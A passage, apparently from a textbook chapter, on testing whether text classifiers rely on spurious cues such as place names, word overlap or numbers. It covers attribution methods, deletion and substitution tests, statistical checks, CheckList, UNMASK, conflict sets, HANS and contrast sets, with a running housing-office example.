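The researchers used path patching to find which parts of the model were responsible for the cue name's effect. They ran the model on a review with the cue name, and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They then copied one component's activations from the second run into the first and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the small networks between them, which process each token separately.

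A few attention heads in the last layers, which the researchers call label heads, had the largest effects. An early network adds information to the name, and the label heads copy it to the position where the model predicts the label. This route reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gained on negative ones, so other parts of the model also contributed.

The researchers call this a premature decision. The heads are in the model's late layers, but they copy information stored at the actor's name. In GPT-2, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so this information cannot reflect anything the reviewer writes afterwards.

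They turned this finding into a new method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads H whose output strongly favours one label, and then scores each token i:

score(i) = Σ₍ₗ,ₕ₎∈H A(i) · LD(i)

For head h in layer l, A(i) is the attention from the final position to token i. LD(i) is how strongly the information the head would copy from that token favours one label over the other. A token scores highly only if the head attends to it and its information strongly favours one label.

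The method needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needs a thousand or more. It separated cue names from random names better than integrated gradients and about as well as LIME, with a wider gap than LIME between the two groups' typical scores. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", the highest-scoring word was "10", compared with "vampire" under LIME and "annoy" under integrated gradients. "10" scores higher than "4" because the meaning of the rating becomes clear only once the model has processed both numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the method could highlight a full stop where the model has gathered information from the whole sentence.

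A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by only 6 after the label heads were switched off. Switching them off changed accuracy on reviews with the original actors by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews that mentioned the actor linked to praise.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) suggests that other cues may be harder to disable. Khan, P and Shaik tested Laya, a classifier that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description that is supposed to define it. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description in 67% of 320 test questions.

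No single attention head was responsible for the model following the misleading name, since switching off any one head reduced how often this happened by at most 9 percentage points. Switching off the 80 most influential heads reduced it much further, but also cut accuracy on unaltered questions from 90% to 42%. A narrower intervention reduced it to 16% of the questions and kept accuracy on unaltered ones at 90%. Each option has a marker token from which the model computes its score, and the researchers blocked the attention from each marker to its own option's name in four middle layers.

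They also found that how much attention a head paid to the names did not predict how much switching it off would matter. The correlation was 0.01 across 448 heads and 0.73 across groups of layers, though these groups overlapped. The lack of correlation for individual heads is a reason to check word rankings based on attention, such as those of Wang and colleagues, against another method.

The two studies differ in model, task and cue, and Khan and colleagues used only synthetic questions. The cue's frequency may also matter. When Eshuijs and colleagues made an actor's name rarer in the training data, more components were involved in processing it. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head no longer responded differently to the cue name and a random one.

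## Deleting, masking and swapping the suspected words

Attribution scores can suggest that a classifier relies on "Leeds", but a direct test is to change that word, keep the rest of the letter the same and run the classifier again. The housing office could change the sentence "My flat in Leeds has had no heating since Sunday" in several ways, each of which tests something different.

| Change | Result | What it estimates |
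|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "My flat in has had no heating since Sunday" | The effect of the name plus the effect of a broken sentence |
| Mask it | The model's placeholder token stands where "Leeds" was | The effect of hiding the name, if the model treats the placeholder as a missing word |
| Use a neutral phrase | "My flat in this city has had no heating since Sunday" | The effect of naming Leeds compared with naming no city |
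| Substitute a word of the same kind | "My flat in Bradford has had no heating since Sunday" | The effect of Leeds compared with another city |
| Retrain without the cue | A new classifier, trained on letters without city names | How well the remaining words predict the label |

Deletion and masking are forms of ablation. Substitution gives the most natural text, but swapping "Leeds" for "Bradford" can't detect a classifier that treats any city name as a sign of urgency, because both names would have the same effect. Replacing the city name with a neutral phrase can detect this. Retraining measures what the data contain, but the new classifier may work differently from the one the office wants to test.

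*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) makes similar distinctions for speech models that match sentences across languages, where names that sound alike could be enough to identify a match. Masking the names tests whether matching depends on them, and keeping only the names tests whether they are sufficient. Swapping them for others of the same type tests whether the model distinguishes between specific names.

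### Why deletion misleads

A classifier may change its prediction because the edited text is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of each image. A new classifier trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

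Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, the altered words clearly caused the change in its output, because the tester changed nothing else. They object instead that the model's response to a strange input depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, while people expect a test to reveal what the model learned from the data. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the placeholder, which never appeared in training, so the model has had no chance to learn a sensible answer.

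One study compared five ways of removing random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, treating a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered input was less unusual for the model. The best methods were replacing the words with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. On film-review sentences, deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Replacing them with a language model's suggestions often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, but accuracy is a poor measure of how unusual the input is in this case, because a fluent replacement can change the sentence's meaning.

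Their remedy is to add to the training data a copy of every example with 50% to 95% of its words removed and its label kept. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. The office would have to do this before deployment, because it would learn little about a classifier already in use from testing a specially trained copy.

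These experiments removed much more of the input than one city name, so deleting "Leeds" from a long letter probably causes less distortion. Deletion can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a cue look harmless when another cue can replace it. Suppose "Leeds" and a Leeds postcode each add 1.39 to the log-odds of a letter whose other words add up to −1.0:

| Cues left in the letter | Log-odds | Probability of urgent | Prediction |
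|---|---|---|---|
| City and postcode | 1.78 | 0.86 | Urgent |
| Either one alone | 0.39 | 0.60 | Urgent |
| Neither | −1.00 | 0.27 | Not urgent |

Deleting either cue alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a tester who counted only changed labels would conclude that the model relies on neither. The office should therefore edit related cues together as well as separately, and record the probabilities. Similarly, deleting the film ratings changed far fewer predictions than inverting them.

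Retraining makes redundancy worse because the new classifier can learn to use another word that carries the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the researcher masks "great" and retrains, the new model can still predict the sentiment from "liked". They therefore mask the most important words, retrain, score the remaining words again with the new model, and repeat. In a set of medical records with many redundancies, only this repeated version showed that gradient scores had identified words that mattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes another problem, a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores based on removal and retraining.

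Whether words are deleted or replaced can reverse the conclusion. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They measured how often the chosen words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. For a Llama 3.2 model on an NLI dataset, the chosen words did better than the random set 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same data, both figures were about 77%. On long film reviews, the Llama model scored higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

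Basu and Chakraborty found that the chosen words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 deletion tests, which they would have missed without the random sets. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) also reports that rankings of attribution methods change with the type of edit. It recommends having a language model write the replacements, which kept the text close to what the tested model normally sees. For the housing office, this means trying at least two kinds of edit and comparing "Leeds" with other words from the same letters.

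### A worked substitution test

The office takes 200 new letters that mention Leeds and replaces the city with Bradford. It doesn't need to know the correct labels, only that the swap doesn't change them. As a control, it takes 200 letters that mention Bradford and replaces that with Hull. These are the invented results:

| | Leeds to Bradford | Bradford to Hull |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent to not urgent | 38 | 4 |
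| Not urgent to urgent | 2 | 3 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 3.5% |
| Net fall in urgent predictions | 18 points | 0.5 points |

The flip rate is the share of letters whose predicted label changes. It includes letters so close to the decision boundary that almost any edit would change their label. If "Leeds" had no particular effect, those labels should change in either direction about equally often.

The exact form of McNemar's test checks this. It ignores the 160 letters whose label stayed the same and treats the other 40 like coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 38 to 2, in either direction, is

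p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + C(40, 2)] / 2⁴⁰ = 2 × (1 + 40 + 780) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of 40. For the control, seven letters must split at least as unevenly as 4 to 3, so p = 1. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) also uses McNemar's test, to check whether swapping names made it harder for language models to identify the company in a text.

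The small p-value shows that the swap moved predictions towards "not urgent", but not why. The swap can produce a Bradford address on a street that exists only in Leeds, and the classifier might tend to label letters with such oddities "not urgent". But the control letters have a similar mismatch after editing, and their predictions hardly moved. The difference in net movement between the two swaps is 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 24. For a fair comparison, the two groups should start with similar predicted probabilities, because a letter that the classifier already labels "not urgent" can't move to that label.

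The flip rate also depends on how many letters are near the decision boundary. If "Leeds" adds 1.39 to every letter's log-odds, replacing it lowers the log-odds of all 200 letters but flips only those whose other words add up to between −1.39 and 0. The average change in log-odds is therefore a better measure of the word's influence, while the flip rate is closer to what tenants would experience.

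The test can also be reversed by adding "Leeds" to letters from other cities, to see whether the name can make the classifier label a letter urgent. This matters because the harm in the example comes from letters that the classifier wrongly moves up the queue.

### Choosing the replacement names

A swap measures only the difference between two names. Replacing "Leeds" with "Bradford" lowers the log-odds by 1 if "Leeds" adds 1 and "Bradford" adds nothing, but also if "Leeds" adds nothing and "Bradford" subtracts 1. The control is evidence against the second explanation, since replacing "Bradford" with "Hull" didn't switch many letters to urgent. But "Bradford" and "Hull" could both be associated with non-urgent letters, so the office should try perhaps ten cities and report each result as well as the average.

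The ten edited versions of each letter aren't independent observations, so the office should first average the change in log-odds over them and then test the 200 averages, not the 2,000 individual changes. If some tenants wrote several letters, it should also average over each tenant's letters.

Names also differ in how often they appear in the model's training data. "Leeds" may be one token, while the model may split a rarer name such as "Mytholmroyd" into several. Swapping one for the other changes the length of the input and replaces a common name with a rare one. Any effect could come from that rarity, so the replacement should be about as frequent in the training data as the original name and have a similar number of tokens. When no close match exists, a control swap from a common city to a town as rare as the replacement can help estimate how much rarity matters.

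The edited letter also has to make sense. The office should replace every mention of the city and change the postcode, dialling code and nearby place names to match. It should leave "Leeds" unchanged in "Leeds United" or a tenant's surname. Someone who hasn't seen the model's predictions should read a sample of the edited letters to check that the labels are still correct.

### Numbers need two kinds of edit

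House numbers and reference numbers usually don't affect urgency, so the office can swap them for others with the same number of digits. But changing the number or unit in "no heating for 20 days" may change the correct label. The office can instead rewrite the duration as "nearly three weeks", which should have little effect on the prediction.

A classifier that ignores all numbers would pass that test perfectly, so the office also needs edits that should change the label, such as replacing "20 days" with "20 minutes". In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) used both kinds of edit on factual claims that language models had to label true or false from accompanying evidence. For example, they could change "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent", which keeps the claim true, or to "between 30 and 40 percent", which makes it false. They checked the edited claims by hand and removed invalid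 ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, was right on 93.1% of claims whose new range excluded the correct figure, but it accepted only 43.9% of claims whose range included the correct figure, compared with 82.7% of the original true claims. It seems to have rejected many claims simply because they contained a range. A test with only false ranges would have missed this and suggested that the model compared the numbers carefully. GPT-5 had the problem to a lesser extent. It scored 92.0% on the false ranges and 73.4% on the true ones, compared with 76.2% on the originals.

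Masking numbers can also make the correct answer debatable. Aarnes and Setty replaced the digits in claims with hash signs and counted "false" as the correct answer. Without examples in the prompt, no model scored above 26%. The models often treated the hash signs as placeholders and answered "true". That seems a defensible reading of a claim with its figure hidden, so the low scores are weak evidence of poor numerical reasoning.

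Some numerals are parts of names. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) excludes cases like "5G" and "COVID-19" when selecting claims with numbers to edit. An edited number also has to stay consistent with related figures in the text. If a tenant writes that the boiler broke on 3 March and has been off for 12 days, changing only one of the figures could create a contradiction.

### Location swaps in CheckList

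*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made swap tests widely known with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing a language model's abilities one at a time. One type of CheckList test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For sentiment classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped locations in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" for "Canada" in a request for new flights. A model failed if its predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

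They tested three commercial services in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for four kinds of edit.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap locations | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swap people's names | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Swap neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
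| Swap two adjacent letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The services have changed since then, so these figures are of historical interest. Three of the five systems failed more often when the researchers swapped neutral words such as "that" and "the" than when they swapped place names, and for the other two the difference was less than five percentage points, so the results don't show a special weakness for place names. The failure rate also counts changes in both directions together, so it doesn't show whether any location made the systems rate a tweet as more positive.

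Whether swapping a name should change the answer depends on the task. CheckList also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions were duplicates. Replacing a name with the same new name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, but BERT failed 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. Changing the name in only one question should make the pair non-duplicates, and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. A model trained to ignore names would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

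*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such tests for newer models, including swaps of names within the same category. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies CheckList-style tests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered 47 of 50 original questions correctly. On versions edited to test negation, GPT-4o got 42 right and Gemini got 32.

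### Words for people and places in toxicity scores

Swap tests can also show whether a word causes the model to flag a text or only appears in texts it flags. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) studied Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. It gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17.

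The researchers searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores. They then inserted each word into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and recorded the new scores. Slurs that the model recognised raised the score of nearly every template. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" mainly raised scores in the middle of the range, so a test using only clearly friendly or clearly hostile sentences could have missed their effect. Other words had little effect, either because the model had flagged the tweets containing them for other reasons or because it did not recognise a local insult.

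People still have to judge whether an effect is a fault. Ghosh and colleagues asked people in each country to rate the words. In India, raters found the group containing "muslim" not significantly more offensive than the group that barely changed the scores. So the model treated the two groups differently even though local raters found them similarly inoffensive.

### Personal names from different countries

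Templates offer control, but their simple sentences may not resemble the texts a classifier will process. In *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) proposed making the swaps in unlabelled texts from the target setting instead. A named-entity recogniser finds the names, and a program replaces them with common names or locations associated with a particular country.

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) applied the method in a second study, *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, to 8,891 random English tweets and several widely used classifiers. They made 50 random variations of each tweet for every country by swapping personal names, such as common Moroccan first names and surnames. The results therefore don't show how mentioning Morocco itself affects predictions, although the abstract says that "certain country names" strongly influence them.

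The table shows how much the number of tweets with each predicted label changed relative to the original tweets.

| Names from | Negative | Positive | Anger | Optimism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% | +2.7% | +0.6% | +23.5% |
| United States | +5.0% | −4.9% | +4.0% | −0.5% | +22.0% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% | +8.7% | −6.1% | +10.0% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% | +60.3% | −33.2% | +2.0% |

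Every country's names, including British and American ones, increased negative predictions and reduced positive ones. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happened because the edited tweets were slightly unnatural. A tester who tried only Indian names might have attributed the whole 7.9% rise to the names being Indian, even though British names caused a 5.4% rise. Comparing countries with one another removes much of this shared effect.

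The increase in anger for Moroccan names is much too large to explain in this way, but it is an average over many names, so a few of them could be responsible. The hate-speech figures look large partly because the label was rare. Predictions of no hate speech fell by only 0.2% with British names, which implies that the classifier had originally labelled only about 1% of the tweets as hate speech.

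Barriere and Cifuentes also tested whether a name's familiarity mattered. They compared versions of the same tweet that differed only in the name, measuring how surprising each was to the language model. More surprising versions tended to get a lower probability of positive sentiment, with an average correlation of about −0.14. This weak relationship is a reason to match names by familiarity when testing for an effect of nationality.

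### Automating the search and the edits

Most of these tests start from a cue that someone already suspects. With UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate the whole process, from finding the cue to repairing the classifier. Their main experiment used 5,000 examples from MNLI, the NLI dataset.

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One pattern is true when the hypothesis contains a word such as "not" or "never".
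2. **Check the code.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for errors, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. Removing duplicates and invalid patterns reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. **Filter by statistics.** The program runs the code on all 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that pass the significance tests described earlier. It then ranks them by strength, frequency and precision, and selects the top ten.
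4. **Screen the classifier.** The program selects examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it. It checks whether the trained classifier wrongly predicts that label more often there than on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. **Edit the examples.** GPT-4o removes the pattern while trying to preserve the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the new label without seeing the old one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
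6. **Measure the change.** For each original x and its edited version x′, the program calculates Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x), where y is the label associated with the pattern. It confirms that the classifier relies on the pattern if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level.

The table shows five of the ten patterns, nine of which met this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

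| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, points | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
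| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The "No" in the last row is tentative. The average change was larger than that of the confirmed pattern above it, but the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test of that size had a power of 0.34, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect they observed. They think the classifiers probably don't rely on the pattern, but the result is inconclusive.

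The test confirmed none of the five patterns it could check in one set of film reviews, and none of the eight in another. These patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express what the task measures. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in some other way, and BERT apparently classified the new wording as well as the old. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

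On CivilComments, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six contained words for religious, ethnic or other identity groups, and removing religious terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a genuine, though not decisive, cue for toxicity, so the test can confirm that a model depends on a pattern without showing that the pattern is spurious.

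### Language models as editor and judge

UNMASK's tests depend on the quality of its edits. Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different developers as the editor and the judge to reduce the risk that both would make the same errors. The judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the majority human label 80.3% of the time on a deliberately ambiguous set of NLI examples. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the judge had accepted and found that 94 preserved the correct label, including 45 of the 50 NLI edits.

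That is a good result, but the remaining errors could matter because the changes in probability are small. Suppose 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair. A perfect classifier would lower its probability of contradiction from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for those pairs, so the average probability would fall by up to 10 points even if the classifier did not rely on the pattern. The reported fall for negation was 7.9 points.

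There are two reasons to think the true distortion is smaller. The five doubtful NLI edits were borderline cases, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". RoBERTa was also tested on the same edits as BERT, and its predictions barely changed for three patterns that BERT relied on. If many of those edits had changed the correct label, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too. This second argument doesn't apply to the six patterns that affected both models.

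A control edit would help, such as one that changes the sentence about as much but leaves the pattern in place, but UNMASK compares each edit only with the original. It also removes several patterns at once if they occur in the same example, so Δp is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns one at a time on CivilComments, exclamations no longer met the test for BERT.

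When the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o in the search, its suggestions included nine of the original ten patterns, so the method doesn't depend on one proprietary model for suggestions. Ravuru and Srivastava did not repeat the editing stage with gpt-oss-120b. With either model, the method cannot handle patterns that are hard to express in a line of code, such as a general topic or writing style.

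### Using the confirmed patterns for repair

The same lines of code can divide the training data into groups by pattern and label, as many repair methods require. On NLI, the most successful method trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the patterns, and gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. This encourages BERT to learn what the patterns can't explain. BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set in which the words shared by the two sentences are misleading, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

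On CivilComments, the best method retrained only the language model's final layer, using balanced groups formed automatically. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study by Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups worked about as well. The same method did not help on NLI, where it reduced BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points.

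The search for patterns contributed to the improvement. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed the groups from the ten words with the highest PMI, BERT reached 64.8%, or 68.2% with a statistically filtered PMI-based list. The top PMI words were all insults, and none named an identity group. With a different repair method, however, the PMI words gave better worst-group accuracy than UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% against 66.0%.

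The edits added little to the repair. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with only the nine patterns that passed the one-at-a-time test and 70.7% with all ten. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was two to three points.

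## Test sets in which the cue points to the wrong label

A substitution test shows whether a word changes a classifier's predictions, but not how often those predictions are wrong. To measure that, the housing office needs letters in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as a Leeds tenant's question about parking permits. A collection of such letters is called a conflict set, and searching for them is a form of adversarial probing. A classifier that relies on "Leeds" and one that relies on the complaint give the same answer on most test letters but different answers on a conflict set, as they would on the held-out passages in the 2 × 2 grids of competing features.

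### Selecting conflicting letters from held-out data

The cheapest conflict set needs no new writing. Suppose the office kept another 10,000 letters out of training, with the same make-up as the training letters. It picks out the ones that aren't urgent and counts how many the classifier wrongly marks as urgent. These are the invented results:

| Non-urgent held-out letters | Marked urgent | Total | Error rate |
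|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Leeds | 24 | 80 | 30.0% |
| Do not mention Leeds | 394 | 4,920 | 8.0% |

Leaving out the urgent letters matters, because even a perfect classifier would mark more Leeds letters as urgent overall. A two-proportion test compares the error rates. If the city made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 418 / 5,000, or 0.0836, and

z = (0.300 − 0.080) / √(0.0836 × 0.9164 × (1/80 + 1/4,920)) = 0.220 / 0.0312 ≈ 7

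A gap of seven standard errors can't plausibly be due to chance. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same test to screen their patterns, but they ran it on training examples, where a classifier may have memorised the exceptions.

A random test set of 2,000 letters would contain only about 16 conflicting ones (non-urgent letters from Leeds), too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Five errors among them would give a similar rate, 31%, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 56%.

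A large z also doesn't show that the city name caused the errors, because Leeds letters may differ from the others in other ways. Suppose the classifier ignores city names, and the only non-urgent letters it wrongly flags are 40% of those that thank the office for a repair. If 60 of the 80 Leeds letters and 985 of the other 4,920 are such thank-you notes, it will flag 24 Leeds letters and 394 others, the same numbers as in the table. The office can check for this by comparing thank-you notes from Leeds with those from elsewhere, but it can only make such comparisons for differences it has thought of.

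Some public test sets also follow this principle. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes one called PISP, whose NLI examples go against the usual link between a pattern in the hypothesis and a label.

### Mirroring the cue words

When naturally occurring examples in which the cue points to the wrong label are too rare, researchers construct them. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, for a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses between two warrants, which are assumptions that might connect them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

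BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was relying on word cues, and measured each cue in two ways. A cue's coverage is the share of examples in which exactly one of the two warrants contains it, and its productivity is the share of those examples in which that warrant is correct. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Choosing the warrant with "not" when only one has it, and guessing otherwise, would therefore score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%.

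In the test set, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so this word alone can't explain the 77%. Other cues included "is", "do", "will not" and "cannot". A BERT model that saw only the warrants, a setup similar to the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, reached 71% in its best run.

Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every example, with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. For the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct in one example of the pair and incorrect in the other, so any rule based on the warrants alone scores exactly 50%. BERT's best run on this set scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

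They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but the accuracy alone can't show that. Suppose the wording of a warrant adds 2 to its log-odds in both copies, while a weak grasp of the argument adds 1 in the original and subtracts 1 in the mirrored copy. The totals are 3 and 1, so the model chooses the same warrant both times and scores 50%. Comparing the warrant's probability in the two copies would reveal that the model has learned something about the argument.

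### HANS and the word-overlap cue

In NLI, the cue can be a relation between two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. They tested three versions of this rule with a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The last two columns of the table count the MNLI training examples that fit each rule and those that break it. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

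| Part of the premise that the hypothesis repeats | Pair that breaks the rule | Fit | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of its words, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

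Even the 261 exceptions provide little training signal against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could keep the rule and classify these cases correctly by using negation as a second cue.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

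Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule gave the right label. When it gave the wrong label, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT did best overall but scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

### Contrast sets

HANS sentences come from templates, whereas Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) started from real test examples in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts, mostly the dataset's creators, made small edits to each example that usually changed its correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because the edits are small, most cues from the original remain and now accompany a different label. In one film review, the edit turns complaints into praise but keeps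 the director's name.

The experts did not consult a model while editing, so that the sets would not target one model's quirks. The housing office could apply the method by changing "no heating since Sunday" to "the heating back since Sunday" in an urgent Leeds letter. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, and at that pace 200 edits would take between three and ten hours.

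The researchers reported accuracy on the edited examples and consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. The table shows three of the datasets, each with one edit per original. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is the consistency to expect if getting one version right were independent of getting the other right.

| Dataset and task | Original | Edited | Consistency | Product |
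|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| UD English, attaching phrases in a sentence | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

The second row is the clearest sign of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser that always attaches "with" to the same word gets one version right and the other wrong, which lowers consistency below the product.

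Low consistency may just reflect low accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) compares each model with hypothetical models of equal accuracy. The MC-TACO model's consistency was only 8.0%, but that was higher than 95.2% of equally accurate models, while the parser had almost no chance of being more consistent than an equally accurate model.

### How later models do

Larger models have improved on these sets, though unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on HANS examples without fine-tuning them. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy where the overlap rule is right, then accuracy where it is wrong, rounded to the nearest percent.

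| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Any words | Run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54% | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B shows the same pattern as the 2019 models, while Mistral-7B does better where the rule is wrong. A model's score on ordinary test data helps to interpret such results. When Yuan and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% where the rule was right and 0% where it was wrong. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI, about what a model would get by answering "entailment" to everything, so its HANS scores aren't evidence that it relied on shared words at all.

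Fine-tuning on little data still produces weak results. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, and a Qwen model got 45.1%. The paper's training method raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

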